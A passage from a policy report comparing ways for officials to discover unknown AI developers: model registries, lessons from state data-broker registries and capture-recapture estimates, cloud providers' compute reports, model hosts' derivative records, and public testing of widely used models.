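Most proposals for finding unknown developers elsewhere rely on one of four groups. The triggers below are examples, since many of the proposals do not set exact figures.

| Who acts | Example of a trigger | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training a model above a set size | Owner, size, training methods, data and known abilities |
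| Cloud providers | Renting a customer more than a set number of chip-hours | Customer's identity and amount of computing |
| Model hosts | A model passing a set number of downloads | Parent model, uploader's account and downloads |
| Public testing bodies | Wide use of a model, whoever made it | The testers' own results |

### A national registry for large models

In the 2023 Carnegie Endowment article *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments create registries of large AI models. Developers would give the government basic information in confidence, including a model's size, how they trained it and what it can do, so that officials could learn about the industry before deciding on stricter rules.

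A registry of this kind would include Developer B, which the FRONTIER Act's registry omits because B has no revenue. It might include C or E, depending on the threshold and on whether it covered specialised models. It would include D only if it also covered modifications. Registering could take developers little work, since they already know most of the answers, but the registry would hold trade secrets and would need good protection against theft.

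A developer that ignores the law would also be missing from a registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposes that other companies be allowed to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary penalty. A bank or hospital would check the registry before choosing a supplier, as Huawei's app store checks for a filing. This would give developers a commercial reason to register, much as the 2013 drug-compounding law did for pharmacies that wanted hospital customers.

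This works less well for open-weight models. C might have no American customers and no interest in registering, yet thousands of American companies could be using its model. A strict rule would make them all stop using it. The law could instead let a host or the first business user register the model on C's behalf, though neither would know much about how C trained it. Someone who runs a model privately to commit crimes also will not check a registry.

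### Data brokers missing from state registries

American data broker registries show that many companies may fail to register even when the duty is clear and the form is short. Data brokers collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require them to register.

In 2025 two privacy advocacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the four lists to look for companies that had registered in at least one of these states but not in the others.

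| State | Companies registered elsewhere but not there |
|---|---|
| Texas | 524 |
| Oregon | 475 |
| Vermont | 309 |
| California | 291 |

Not all of these companies have broken the law, since states define data brokers differently and some companies may do no relevant business in a particular state. Still, the comparison gave officials hundreds of names to investigate, and it cost very little because the lists were public.

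California's privacy agency sought a $46,000 fine from National Public Data, a data broker that registered 230 days late, after investigators had contacted it. The company had already suffered a breach that exposed many Social Security numbers. The fine, $200 for each day of delay, is small compared with the harm such a breach can do.

Comparing lists cannot directly reveal a company that is on none of them, but statisticians can estimate how many there are. If n₁ companies are on one list, n₂ are on another and m are on both, the estimated total is

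N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose one list has 400 companies, another has 300, and 200 are on both. The second list contains half of the companies on the first. If it also contains half of all companies, there are 600 in total. The two lists together contain 500, so about 100 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make a company more likely to be on the other. In practice, a company with a careful lawyer will probably register everywhere, while a dishonest company will probably avoid every list, so the estimate will usually be too low. AI regulators could apply the method to, for example, an official registry and a list of models that hospitals report using. This works only if several bodies keep lists and agree on how to name developers and models.

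### What cloud providers could report

When developers rent chips, cloud providers already record which chips they used, for how long and how the chips were connected, because the providers need this for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of these records as possible now. The paper also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

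At the chip speed and price used earlier, the five developers' training runs would look like this in a cloud provider's records.

| Developer | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 690 million | $1.4 billion |
| B | 140 million | $280 million |
| C | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| D | 7,000 | $14,000 |
| E | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |

A duty to report any customer that uses more than a million chip-hours a year would reveal every developer except D, provided they all rented their chips from companies subject to the law. It would reveal B before B released anything. It could also reveal E, which a registry based on revenue or on general-purpose models would miss because E is a university with a specialised model.

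But a million chip-hours a year is only about 115 chips running continuously. Many companies rent that many chips to run models for customers, without training any. Providers would therefore need to tell training apart from other work. Ansari cites software that did this with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic, when nobody was trying to deceive it. Suppose 1,000 customers pass the threshold, 20 of them train large models, and the software is right 95% of the time about both groups. It would find 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 49 others.

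A developer could stay below the threshold by spreading its work across providers. C, for example, could rent 700,000 chip-hours from each of three companies. Splitting one training run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could run different stages with different providers. To detect this, somebody would have to add up the providers' reports, as with Archegos's swaps. Developers that own their chips would not appear in cloud records at all, so those records could miss some universities as well as the largest laboratories.

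Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests covering hardware that developers own by auditing large data centres and keeping a registry of advanced chips, each with a unique identity. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that a chip was busy with undeclared training. Belfield designed these measures for the biggest training runs, and accepts that they become less useful if better algorithms or widely distributed training let developers manage with less concentrated computing. Counters built into chips could eventually measure training directly, but Ansari cites estimates of up to four years to develop them and another four to deploy them widely.

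Small developers would have little extra work because the provider does the reporting. Privacy is the greater concern. Computing records can reveal a company's plans to a government that may also buy from the company or a competitor, and identity checks would end anonymous use of large clusters. A high threshold would protect most customers, since few hobbyists spend $2 million on chips.

The United States came close to a narrower system. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024, but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. Trump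 left the 2021 order in place, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so American cloud providers seem to have no general duty to verify customers or report their training runs.

Executive Order 14110 is weaker evidence that reporting by cloud providers is workable than Ansari suggests. The order only told the Commerce Department to propose a rule, and providers never had to comply with it. The proposed rule covered foreign customers, so it would also have missed American start-ups. The order's separate reporting threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. C could complete its training run in about six weeks with 2,000 of those chips, far below the threshold.

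### What model hosts could record

Cloud records would rarely reveal a firm like D, whose fine-tuning costs $14,000. But if D publishes its copy, the host can see it. A law could require large hosts to record which model each one was derived from and report the most popular derivatives to a regulator. About 2,900 models account for half of Hugging Face's downloads, so a download threshold would keep the number of reports manageable.

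Hosts could check the parent labels by comparing weights. At Ritch's estimated price, checking a day's 2,400 new uploads would cost around $72, plus storage and data transfer. Checking larger models would cost more. Uploaders would have to fill in one extra field, a trivial burden for a small developer.

If a base model turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials could use the records to warn the people who publish its derivatives, as investigators used batch numbers to trace the contaminated steroid. The records would not show who had downloaded those derivatives unless hosts also kept records of users, which would be far more intrusive. Some people, such as researchers living under repressive governments, have good reasons to publish anonymously, and a host can record where a model came from without asking for its uploader's real name.

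Hosts would still miss unpublished copies, including D's if D only sold access to its model. Strict rules at one site could also push uploaders to other sites, as Civitai's ban did.

### Testing models that people already use

Public bodies can also start with the models, whoever made them, as the American and British testing institutes did with Kimi K3. A standing programme would choose models by how widely people use them. It could rank them by downloads, or ask hospitals, banks and government departments which ones they rely on. If apps had to name their models, as they do in China, testers could find many models by checking the apps.

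This would cost small developers nothing, and testers would not need to collect personal data. They would find C, and also D if its copy became popular. In the EU, test results could also support the scientific panel's alerts about models that may deserve designation. E's model has few users, so testers would be more likely to learn of it from scientific papers.

Testing capacity is the main limit. If a proper evaluation takes two people two weeks, a unit of 40 people could test about 460 models a year. That would cover the main base models and some of their derivatives, but not all of the 2,900 most downloaded models, some of which change during the year. Automated tests could cover many more, but would give less reliable results. Testers also cannot examine a closed model that its developer does not offer to the public, and they usually test open-weight models after release.

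Choosing only popular models would repeat the mistake of watching only large developers, so a testing body should also examine some at random. If 1% of all models had a dangerous property, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including none. Finding none would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of models have the property, assuming the tests can detect it. But 1% of the models on Hugging Face is nearly 33,000, and even a very small share could include one that a criminal wants. A random sample can help officials estimate how common a problem is among developers who never report, but it will identify few of the developers responsible.
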